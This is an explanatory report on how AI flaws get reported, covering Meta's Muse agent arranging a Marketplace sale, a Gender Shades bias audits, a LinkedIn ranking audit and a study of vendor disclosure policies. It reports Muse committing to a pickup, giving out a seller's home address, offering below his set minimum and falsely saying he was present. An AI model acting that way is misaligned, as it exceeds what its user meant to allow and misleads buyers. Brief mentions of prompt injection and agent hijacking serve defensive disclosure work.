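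An AI agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but this one has some support. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes. Robb and the buyer later reconciled.

### What Robb had allowed

Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could send replies without asking him each time. He thought this only allowed it to answer enquiries, and that it would still check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

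David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, answered Robb's post on X and offered to investigate. He added that in similar cases Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

After reviewing the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. EconoTimes reported that Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". The two statements are compatible, because Muse had permission to send the address but Robb hadn't understood that he had given that permission.

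When the Associated Press asked, Meta did acknowledge a different error, without further comment. Muse had apparently suggested to a buyer for another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. A broad permission can't explain this error, because Muse didn't follow a specific instruction Robb had given.

According to Robb, Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer. By 20 October nobody had reported that the new prompt was in use. The new prompt would do little for people who have already chosen "Allow Always" unless Meta asks them again.

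Meta has not published its review or the exact wording of the prompt that Robb saw. The public accounts also don't show whether he had set a minimum price for the keyboard, or whether Muse composed "Yep I'm here!" or used a template. It is also unclear what Muse's own safeguard did. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, the Sentinel, which has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. The Sentinel may have checked the message containing the address and found that the standing permission covered it.

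### Three flaws and three teams

Muse made an unauthorised commitment when it accepted the price and arranged the pickup, at least as Robb understood his instructions. It also disclosed personal data and made a false statement. In a large company, each of these problems could go to a different team.

| Flaw | Most suitable team | How it might look in a separate report |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed a price and a visit | Product, which designs the permissions | The seller had switched on automatic replies |
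| Gave out the home address | Privacy | The seller had entered it as the pickup location |
| Said that Robb was there | Product, with whoever trains the model | A short, wrong reply about a keyboard |

A security team would have little to repair, since nobody broke in and Muse was allowed to send the message that gave the buyer the address. The team should still see the report, because someone who wanted home addresses could ask many sellers for theirs, and agents with the same permission might answer. A search for broken access controls wouldn't find the problem, since each agent would be acting within its settings.

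If the company splits the report, each team can close its part as minor. The event was serious because the problems combined to leave a stranger standing outside a home at night, believing that the person inside was ignoring him. Fixing one problem would also leave others in place. If the privacy team removed the address from the template, Muse could still promise meetings at a café and leave buyers waiting there. A clearer prompt wouldn't stop it from claiming to know where Robb was.

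The product team should probably be responsible for the report, because the permission caused most of the trouble. One named person there should rate the severity of the whole event and keep the report open until the other teams have finished.

### How a personal agent differs from a shop's chatbot

BMW Toronto, a car dealer, chose its own chatbot and paid when the chatbot offered too much for a car. Robb would have lost money on Muse's low price, even though Meta had designed the agent and its permissions. Meta therefore has less to lose from a bad bargain than a shop does. It may even gain from agents that close deals without interruptions. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company was exploring commerce as a source of revenue for Muse, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

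The agent may also harm people who never agreed to use it. The buyer travelled to Robb's building for nothing, and the rating he left counted against Robb rather than Meta. If Robb had shared a flat, Muse would have given out his flatmate's address too. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, similarly notes that an agent with access to a user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to that. A company that sells such an agent needs to let people without an account report problems with it.

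Meta can argue that Robb consented by choosing a setting, a defence that a shop rarely has. Air Canada, for example, couldn't say that Jake Moffatt had authorised its chatbot's false answer. Meta has also argued consent in another case. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his specific permission. A Meta spokesperson replied that the feature was "entirely opt-in" and that users had to switch on two separate settings. Aten said he hadn't granted those permissions. Only a record of what the user saw and pressed could settle such a dispute, and Grantham-Philips doesn't mention either side publishing one.

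### Who is bound by the agent's promise

Suppose the man gives up on the refund that the clothes shop's chatbot promised him and lists his worn coat online for £80. He lets an AI agent answer buyers and doesn't read the messages. If the agent agrees to sell the coat for £40, he may have to accept that price.

In the US, the main law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Ohio's rule that a person and an electronic agent can form a contract comes from it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to messages, without a person's review. Under section 14, two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. That wording isn't repeated for contracts between an agent and a person, but an electronic agent by definition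 works without a person's review. The man's ignorance of the £40 is therefore a poor defence.

The Act's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the result. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

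A contract can be made through an agent, but ordinary contract law decides whether one was. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The woman has a good argument from apparent authority, because the messages came from the man's account and mentioned no limit.

The Act's special rule on errors protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's agent, so it would help the woman if she typed £400 instead of £40, but it wouldn't help him. He would have to rely on the general law of mistake, and half price for a worn coat isn't so odd that she should have noticed something was wrong. If he had told the agent to accept nothing below £60, he would probably still be bound by the sale. He would then have a stronger complaint against the company that supplied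 the agent, but the Act doesn't set out what that company owes him.

Robb lives in Toronto, so Canadian law probably applies to his sale. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act also allows an electronic agent and a person to form a contract. The buyer might have had a claim to the keyboard at the agreed price, though few people would go to court over a keyboard.

Neither of these laws covers the disclosure of the address. Canada's federal privacy law might, though Meta could answer that Robb disclosed his own address, using Meta's software. If the law did apply to Meta here, it would accept Robb's consent only if the company could reasonably expect people to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they agree to. Meta would then have to show more than a press of "Allow Always", because what an ordinary seller takes those words to mean would also matter.

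### Approval for each action or standing permission

Robb wanted to avoid bargaining online. If Muse had asked him to approve every message, he would have saved little time. A seller who lists ten items and gets 30 messages about each would be interrupted 300 times to approve replies, and might as well write them himself. He may also stop reading the requests and approve a reply that contains his address because the previous 29 were harmless.

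Standing permission removes the interruptions, but nobody sees an error before the message goes out. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one message out of 200, the chance of at least one such mistake in 300 messages is about 78%. Some mistakes are easy to correct, such as a wrong answer about the keyboard's colour. But if the agent gives a buyer an address it should have kept private, changing the setting afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

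The better solution is for the agent to request the seller's approval depending on what a message would do. The agent could answer questions about the item freely and negotiate above a minimum price. It would ask the seller before accepting a final offer, revealing an address or arranging a meeting. In the example, this might mean ten or twenty requests instead of 300, few enough for the seller to read each one. If he didn't answer, the agent would have to treat that as a no. He might lose a buyer who wanted to come that evening, but that seems an acceptable risk.

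Meta already does something like this when Muse buys things. At the British launch in November, Meta said that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). Permission to read email is also separate from permission to send it. GeekRadar points out that the shopper still has to check the order, because the shoe size can be wrong even when the price is right.

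Selling is harder to control this way. Software can recognise the checkout at the end of a purchase, but two people can agree a Marketplace sale in an ordinary message. The agent or its safeguard has to recognise that "ok, come at nine" is a commitment, and will sometimes miss one. The seller's address is easier to protect, because the seller has typed it in and a simple filter can check outgoing messages for it. Motor1's *Reached Right Into My Car* notes that Facebook itself advises people to meet in public and not to share their home address. Muse could have followed this advice by default.

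An older Marketplace feature avoided most of the risk by doing much less. Sellers could preview and edit an automatic reply while creating a listing, and Facebook sent it when a buyer asked whether the item was still available, as PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* describes. For users of the newer agents, Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, recommends meeting in a public place and not allowing automatic sending if they only want help writing replies. This advice is sensible, but it relies on each user to foresee problems that the company's designers missed.

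### What going public achieved

Robb posted his account on Threads, and a Meta executive contacted him within days. Singleton first answered that Meta had looked into similar reports before and found that the users had given permission. A private report might have brought the same review, but if Meta had handled it as a possible breach of the rules, it would probably have closed the case on that finding. Because the report was public, people could ask whether the permission itself made sense, and Meta apparently agreed to reword it.

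The posts also warned other users, who could still protect themselves by changing a setting. Giving users that chance is one of the better reasons to publicize a flaw before the company fixes it. One person on X said they had deleted Muse. But Robb had advantages that most sellers lack, including an audience and experience explaining technology.

Robb also took some risks by posting. He didn't yet know how much he had permitted Muse to do, and Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote at the time that the screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had gone beyond that. Robb's later updates explained what he had learned about the setting, but many people who saw the first post won't have seen them. Screenshots of a private sale can also expose the buyer, who hadn't chosen to be in the news. Anyone who read about the case also learned that a seller's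 agent might give out a home address on request, weeks before Meta was reported to be planning a clearer prompt.

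## Bias found by outside auditors: Gender Shades and its follow-up

Matt Robb needed only a few screenshots to show what Meta's Muse had done. Bias is harder to report, because the reporter has to compare error rates over many trials. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published such a comparison for three commercial products that label a face as male or female. Two of the three companies announced improvements. Buolamwini tested Amazon's product later that year, and Amazon attacked her methods.

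### The photographs and the error rates

As a graduate student at MIT, Buolamwini helped build an art installation that tracked people's head movements, but the commercial software it used didn't work reliably with darker-skinned users. She then tried photos of herself in several facial-analysis programs, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Some found no face, and the others misclassified her sex.

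One person's photos prove little, so for *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist sorted the faces into six skin types, and the researchers called the lightest three "lighter" and the rest "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii.

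| Share of faces labelled with the wrong sex | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A company that checked only the bottom row could have thought its product was good enough to sell. Separate figures for men and women, or for lighter and darker faces, would also have hidden how badly the products did on darker-skinned women, whose gender a random guess would get right half the time.

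Buolamwini and Gebru analysed South Africa separately to check whether the African portraits were worse photographs and whether that explained the gap. Its 437 portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. In this set, Microsoft's product got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes, so photo quality can't explain the whole gap. Skin colour may not be the only cause, since the products' training photos may also have lacked certain face shapes or hairstyles.

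### Private notice, then publication

Buolamwini followed the practice of coordinated disclosure in security by sending the results to all three companies before they were made public. She sent them in the week before Christmas 2017, in a version of the paper that didn't name the companies. The New York Times named them on 9 February 2018, about seven weeks later.

Unlike most security researchers, Buolamwini and Gebru didn't wait for the companies to fix their products before publishing. IBM released a new version 66 days after being notified, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Publishing a table of error rates gives attackers little help, and it lets customers stop relying on the product for the people it misclassifies.

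IBM was the most cooperative. Ruchir Puri, a senior IBM scientist, answered Buolamwini's email almost at once, and the company tested its new model on its own version of her benchmark. Microsoft first sent a short statement about its commitment to fairness, then announced in June 2018 that it had collected more varied training photos, revised its internal tests and improved the classifier. Face++ had not replied by 6 February, according to the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*.

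### The second test

On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini repeated the test with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of Toronto. They added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) found large improvements at all three companies that Gender Shades had named.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 |
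|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they didn't have to make their products worse for other people. Face++ improved the most on darker-skinned women even though it had not answered Buolamwini before publication, so a company that doesn't reply to an auditor may still be working on the flaw.

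IBM responded faster and more warmly than the other two companies, but its fix was the weakest. It also drew criticism for a database of a million faces that it released in 2019 to make face recognition more accurate. IBM had taken the photos from the image-sharing site Flickr, where people had posted them without agreeing to that use.

### Did public naming cause the repairs?

The results suggest that naming the companies helped. In August 2018, products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, made about as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the named companies' products had made a year earlier. Gender Shades had also put three competitors in one table, so each could see that a rival might fix its product first.

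But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. IBM had also started work well before Buolamwini's notice. Puri told MIT that his team had worked on the new model for eight or nine months and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper".

Even if the study did cause the repairs, the private notice may have mattered more than the publicity, because the same three companies got both. Amazon's case shows how hard it is to separate the two. O'Brien (2019) reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* that Buolamwini emailed Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, in the summer of 2018. Amazon released a major update in November, two months before her results for its product became public. The update may have been a response to the email, an attempt to avoid bad publicity, or routine.

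Companies can also improve on a known test without improving as much elsewhere. Buolamwini and Gebru kept their set of portraits private, but their paper explained how to build a similar one.

A better experiment would test ten products, notify every company, name five at random and test all ten again. This would be hard to justify to customers of the other five, who wouldn't learn about the flaws until later. Two unnamed companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, but naming probably sped up at least some of the repairs.

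### Amazon's objections

The follow-up came out in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, replied the next day in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's image-analysis service. Wood called the paper misleading and said the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to work together.

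His first objection was that the test measured the wrong function. Guessing someone's sex is facial analysis, while police use facial recognition, which looks for matching faces. Buolamwini replied that companies need to check for bias in every system that analyses faces, and that police can use a person's apparent sex to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. In April, 26 researchers, including a former principal scientist at AWS and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, backed her in an open letter, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

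Wood was right that you can't infer the error rate of facial recognition from that of facial analysis. But Amazon sold both, and the bias in facial analysis was a flaw whether or not recognition had it too. Later in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms. In checks of whether two photos showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for African-American and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

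Wood also said the researchers had used an outdated version. This was a fair point about the product on sale in January, though Buolamwini asked how many customers had switched to the new version. Amazon could have helped by publishing results for both versions.

Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 photos of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had published too little about the photos for anyone to judge the result. The test could also have missed a problem with the darkest faces, because skin colour varies widely within an ethnic group. Buolamwini and Gebru had sorted faces by skin type for this reason.

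In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice, Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year. IBM left the market, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until there was a federal law on it. Buolamwini had always wanted more than better accuracy. In May 2019, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, she had asked Congress to halt police use and warned that people could abuse even an accurate system.

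### How a threshold can reverse the finding

Wood's remaining objection was that the researchers hadn't said which confidence threshold they used. Many classifiers give each answer a confidence score, and the customer can ignore answers that score below a chosen threshold. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% for police.

The confidence threshold can greatly change the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women for its new product, but Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence above 99%, while the researchers had counted whichever label the product rated more likely.

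A confidence threshold can even change which group seems worse off. Suppose a company tests a product on 1,000 people from each of two groups, and the product's confidence scores meet the threshold for 500 people in group A and 900 in group B.

| What counts as a failure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| A wrong answer, counting only confident answers | 5 of 500 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
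| A wrong answer or no confident answer | 505 of 1,000 (50.5%) | 118 of 1,000 (11.8%) |

The company could truthfully say that its confident answers are more accurate for group A, but it would be leaving out that half of group A gets none. If those people have to queue for a manual check, the third row describes their experience best.

The right measure depends on how customers use the product. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't set a confidence threshold, though it later said that it treated matches only as leads. A company should therefore test both the settings it recommends and those its customers use. It should also agree on the measure with the reporter before running the test, so that neither side can choose the one that suits it after seeing the results.

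### How many trials are enough

The 1,270 portraits included about 271 darker-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. IBM's original product got about 94 of the women and one of the men wrong, a gap of 34.4 percentage points. Another set of similar portraits would have given a slightly different gap. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, is approximately:

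1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For IBM the margin is 5.7 points, so the true gap was probably between 29 and 40 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The margin accounts only for chance, not for a badly chosen set of photos or wrong labels.

With ten portraits from each group, the researchers might have seen three errors among the women and none among the men. If both groups had the same error rate, three errors would all fall in the same group about 21% of the time, so a company could reasonably ask for more evidence.

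Measuring a small gap also requires a large sample. After Microsoft's repair, its product misclassified about four of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. If the two groups had equal error rates, all four errors would fall among the women about 3% of the time, so some gap probably remained, but its size is very uncertain. Buolamwini told Congress that even a few percentage points matter when a product analyses millions of faces.

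The same arithmetic applies to the student who got worse discounts from the clothes shop's chatbot under some names. If the chatbot offers discounts to 30% of customers with one name and 20% with another, she needs about 300 conversations per name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a two-point gap, she would need about 7,500 per name. The shop might close her account long before she finished, but it can run that many conversations itself overnight.

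She could also mislead herself by testing too many names. If she compares 20 separate pairs and the chatbot treats them all alike, there is a 64% chance that at least one pair will look different at the usual 5% significance level. The shop should therefore retest the pair she reported in new conversations, rather than accept or reject her original ones.

A useful report of bias lists the product's version and settings, the dates, the exact inputs, the number of trials and failures in each group, and what counted as a failure. The shop should first repeat the test as she ran it. Then it should vary only the name, keep the purchase history the same, and have someone who can't see the names judge which offers are worse. If the gap disappears, the shop should show her the counts.

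### Women in LinkedIn's search results

Recruiters looking for candidates on LinkedIn's Talent Search usually start at the top of the list. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested whether men and women had an equal chance of appearing there. They worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge, using a cheaper, $170-a-month version of its recruiting service. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches.

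LinkedIn had already published results of its own. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes a correction that keeps each sex's share near the top of the list close to its share of all the results. LinkedIn measured success by "skew":

skew = ln(group's share of the top results ÷ group's share of all results)

A skew of zero means the shares are equal. If women make up 40% of all results but only 7 of the first 25, their skew is ln(0.28 ÷ 0.40), or about −0.36. LinkedIn reported that its correction improved the average skew of the worse-off sex in the first 100 results from −0.259 to −0.011, or from 77% of its expected share to 99%.

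Behzad and colleagues found that women were under-represented in the first 25 results of nearly every search they checked for this. Most of the gap disappeared by about the hundredth result. In the 12 searches with almost complete data, the skew was still significantly worse than LinkedIn's figure at 25, 50, 75 and 100 results. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women also dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 results more often than men, by about seven percentage points. The cut-off matters much as the threshold did for Amazon, because a list can look nearly balanced over four pages and still favour men on the first.

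The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers had to guess each person's sex from their first name, though the guesses matched 95% of the time in a manual check of 5,700 profiles. Their guesses about race were much less reliable. They also couldn't see everyone LinkedIn had ranked, and the company may have changed its system since 2019.

The measure can exaggerate a problem. One sex is always at or below its expected share, so the worse-off group's skew can never be above zero, and random errors in the labels tend to push it down. This could explain some of the difference from LinkedIn's −0.011. But random errors wouldn't explain why men were so consistently the group at the top of the list.

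The paper includes no response from LinkedIn. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), the company had promised to explore audits by "vetted external expert groups". Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks hindered them. They ask for more open access, including test profiles that real recruiters can't see, so that an auditor could change only the name on a profile and see whether its ranking changed. LinkedIn could already calculate the skew in the first 25 results from its own complete rankings and publish it beside the figure for the first 100.

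## Where a report can go: 264 vendor policies and the FLARE-AI form

Someone who has measured a bias or saved a chatbot's false promise still has to find a person at the company who will read the report. In 2025 Piao and colleagues looked for the reporting rules of 264 AI vendors. For 96 (36%), they found no reporting channel, not even an email address for security reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

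### Which vendors the study covers

Piao and colleagues took the vendors from nine lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research company whose customers use the lists to choose what to buy. The vendors range from developers such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to makers of coding assistants and data-analysis tools. The sample leaves out companies that only install a chatbot on their websites, such as Air Canada, BMW Toronto and the clothes shop. More than 36% of such companies probably lack a suitable channel, since a car dealer has less reason than an AI developer to expect reports from researchers.

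For each vendor, the researchers searched the contact files that some websites keep for security reports, the main bounty platforms and the web. They say they may have missed some channels. But they checked at least three sources each time, and a customer who wants to report a flaw is unlikely to search harder.

Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme and 8% gave only a security contact. Developers of generative models were the least likely to lack a reporting channel, at 8%, compared with 68% of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That could explain why the vendors expect few security reports, but a bank that uses such a platform to score loan applicants can still treat people unfairly.

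The researchers then split the AI-related text of the 48 policies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher labelled the rest.

### What the policies accept

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
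|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares are calculated from the study's table of counts. Elsewhere in the paper, Piao and colleagues give 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucinations, which don't match the counts.

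These percentages are based on few policies. The 14% for hallucinations means that one of the seven policies that mention them accepts reports about them, and most of the 264 vendors have no stated rule on hallucinations. Vendors may still fix flaws that their policies don't cover. The code editor Cursor has a policy that doesn't mention AI flaws, but the company has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

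Vendors are most willing to accept a flaw described by what an attacker gains, such as another customer's data, and much less willing to accept one that consists of what the model tells its user. The study's table has no separate row for bias, but companies can invite reports of it. The travel company Skyscanner gives testers an example query for finding biased answers.

### Three groups of vendors

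Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups. They called 46 "proactive" because these vendors explain how to report at least some AI flaws. They called another 115 "silent" because these have a reporting channel but no AI rules of their own. The remaining 103 were "restrictive".

The word "restrictive" is a little unfair to most of that last group, because 96 of the 103 vendors had no reporting channel. Many may be young companies that haven't thought about reports yet. Only the other seven explicitly refused AI reports. Tripadvisor had done so since December 2018, under the earliest AI rule in the study. The online marketplace Skroutz excluded its AI chatbot, and the bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary.

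The proactive vendors also differed a lot from one another. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged AI reports and explained what they wanted. Twenty-nine added AI products or attacks to an existing list, often without explanation. Eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed reports about AI behaviour to a separate address or form and paid nothing for them. The classification covers policies up to August 2025, and OpenAI has since begun to pay for some AI safety reports.

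### What the policies leave out

To check whether these policies match the harm AI products cause, Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on press reports. They found 320 incidents up to the end of 2024 that involved vendors in their sample (the paper also gives the number as 319). Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave much attention in their policies to model theft and to inputs designed to fool a model, which together accounted for less than a tenth of the incidents.

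The mismatch is real, but the percentages exaggerate it. A journalist can write about a chatbot's racist answer as soon as someone posts a screenshot, while a company may quietly fix a security vulnerability without any newspaper hearing of it. The database therefore overrepresents visible failures, and it would be a mistake for a company to spend its security budget in proportion to press coverage. Still, a company that has a channel only for security reports will have no good way to hear about the other problems its users experience.

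### The reasons for excluding behaviour

Two examples help test the vendors' stated reasons: the clothes shop's false promise of a refund, and a ranking that puts women below men, like the one Behzad and colleagues found in LinkedIn's search results.

Eight vendors excluded flaws with no demonstrable impact, usually meaning an impact on security. This is the best of the reasons for excluding flaws. A report about the man with the worn coat, or about a job candidate who appears 40th instead of 20th, doesn't describe a security breach, and security engineers may have no idea what to do with it. But that only justifies sending the report to a different team rather than excluding it.

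Seven vendors excluded behaviour they expect from a model. Skyscanner, for example, excludes "acceptable behavior from LLM models". The shop may well expect its chatbot to invent an answer sometimes, but it never meant to refund worn coats. Expecting such errors could also hurt the shop in court, because it could no longer argue that the false promise was unforeseeable. The ranking is harder to judge, since a company can argue that the order reflects each candidate's relevance. LinkedIn would struggle to argue this because it has published a measure of gender balance and its own good results on it. A company without such a standard would have to decide what it considers fair before it could answer the report.

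Five vendors excluded faults that testers can't reproduce consistently. But if the shop's chatbot makes the false promise in one conversation out of 500, an engineer whose software runs 1,500 conversations overnight has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The bias in a ranking may be invisible in any single result but can reappear reliably in totals across many results. Companies should therefore ask how often a fault occurs rather than require it to occur every time.

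Two vendors objected that they couldn't repair such flaws. In the July 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI said that model safety issues are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The objection has some merit, but whether a repair exists often depends on which company receives the report. It would make no sense to retrain a model because it misstates one shop's refund policy, but the shop can give refund questions to a person the same day. Similarly, LinkedIn can adjust the order of its results without waiting for a new model.

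Four vendors considered the risk low. GitHub, for instance, accepted some flaws to keep its product easy to use. A wrongly promised refund is a small matter if it happens once but not if it happens 20 times a day, and the customer who reports it can't know how often it happens.

Another of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, put hallucinations and factually wrong answers in the same category. This reasoning works for someone who tricks a chatbot into being rude to him, because he caused the rudeness himself, but not for a user who loses money because a chatbot made him a false promise.

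In the vendors' favour, Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects the maker of a spellchecker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive or false text. On this view, people simply expect more of AI companies than they used to expect of software companies. They have good reason to, because the user of a spellchecker writes the content, whereas the shop's chatbot wrote the promise itself and gave it to a customer on the shop's behalf.

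### Current programmes at four developers

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March to pay for some flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers, such as biological risks. OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports and can pass them between the two programmes. This helps finders who can't tell what kind of flaw they have, like requilence with the text he took for a leak.

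OpenAI has set a minimum success rate for one type of flaw. If an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak data, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The rule makes triage easier because an engineer can confirm such an attack in a few tries. An engineer who tries an attack five times has a 3% chance of seeing it fail every time if it works half the time, compared with 59% if it works one time in ten.

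The success rate is a poor measure of harm, though. If an attack works one time in ten, an attacker who hides the instructions on a web page that 10,000 agents visit would hijack about 1,000 of them. OpenAI could accept reports of such attacks if the finder supplied results from enough trials, perhaps with a lower reward.

The 50% rule doesn't apply to the other flaws in the programme. If an OpenAI agent, with no attacker involved, sold a user's keyboard and gave out his address as Meta's Muse did, the finder would have to show "plausible and material harm". A stranger waiting outside the user's home at night should be enough. An ordinary false statement or biased answer is less likely to qualify. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. A biased model might not have such a remedy, since perhaps nobody knows which part of its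 training to change.

Google announced its current AI reward programme in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for a flaw, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google wants people to report problems with a model's content through the feedback tools inside its products. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that these tools record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for such issues.

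This is a good reason to collect a single bad answer through a button in the product. The man with the coat wouldn't know the model version, but the tool could record it for him. A button is much less suitable for the student with the discounts, because no single conversation looks wrong and the evidence is hundreds of them under different names.

Anthropic has the clearest rule for both kinds of report, but users have to find it among three documents. Its public bounty excludes problems with a model's answers and gives an email address for the company's model bug bounty. In December 2025 its disclosure policy gave a different address, for user safety. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces the third document, which invites users to report outputs that are "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful" to the user safety address or with the thumbs-down button in the product. That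 wording covers both bias and false promises, and an email has room for a table of results.

Anthropic pays for some flaws in its models' safeguards. Its *Voluntary Commitments* mentions a bounty for weaknesses in its classifiers, which help it detect misuse. But testers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to join Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, so the program doesn't help a customer who finds a flaw by accident.

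Microsoft changed its rules on AI flaws more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to adjust its rewards. It also publishes a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws. One entry covers inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A deterministic output is the same every time, so a promise that appears in one conversation in 500 wouldn't fit that entry. The study doesn't record where Microsoft sends reports of bias or false promises.

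| Company | What it pays for | Where to report bias or a false promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws; harmful or hijacked agents; some other safety flaws | Its form for reporting content; the safety bounty if the flaw leads directly to harm and has a discrete remedy |
| Google | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | The feedback tool in the product |
| Anthropic | Security flaws; weaknesses in safeguards, for invited testers | The user safety address or the thumbs-down button |
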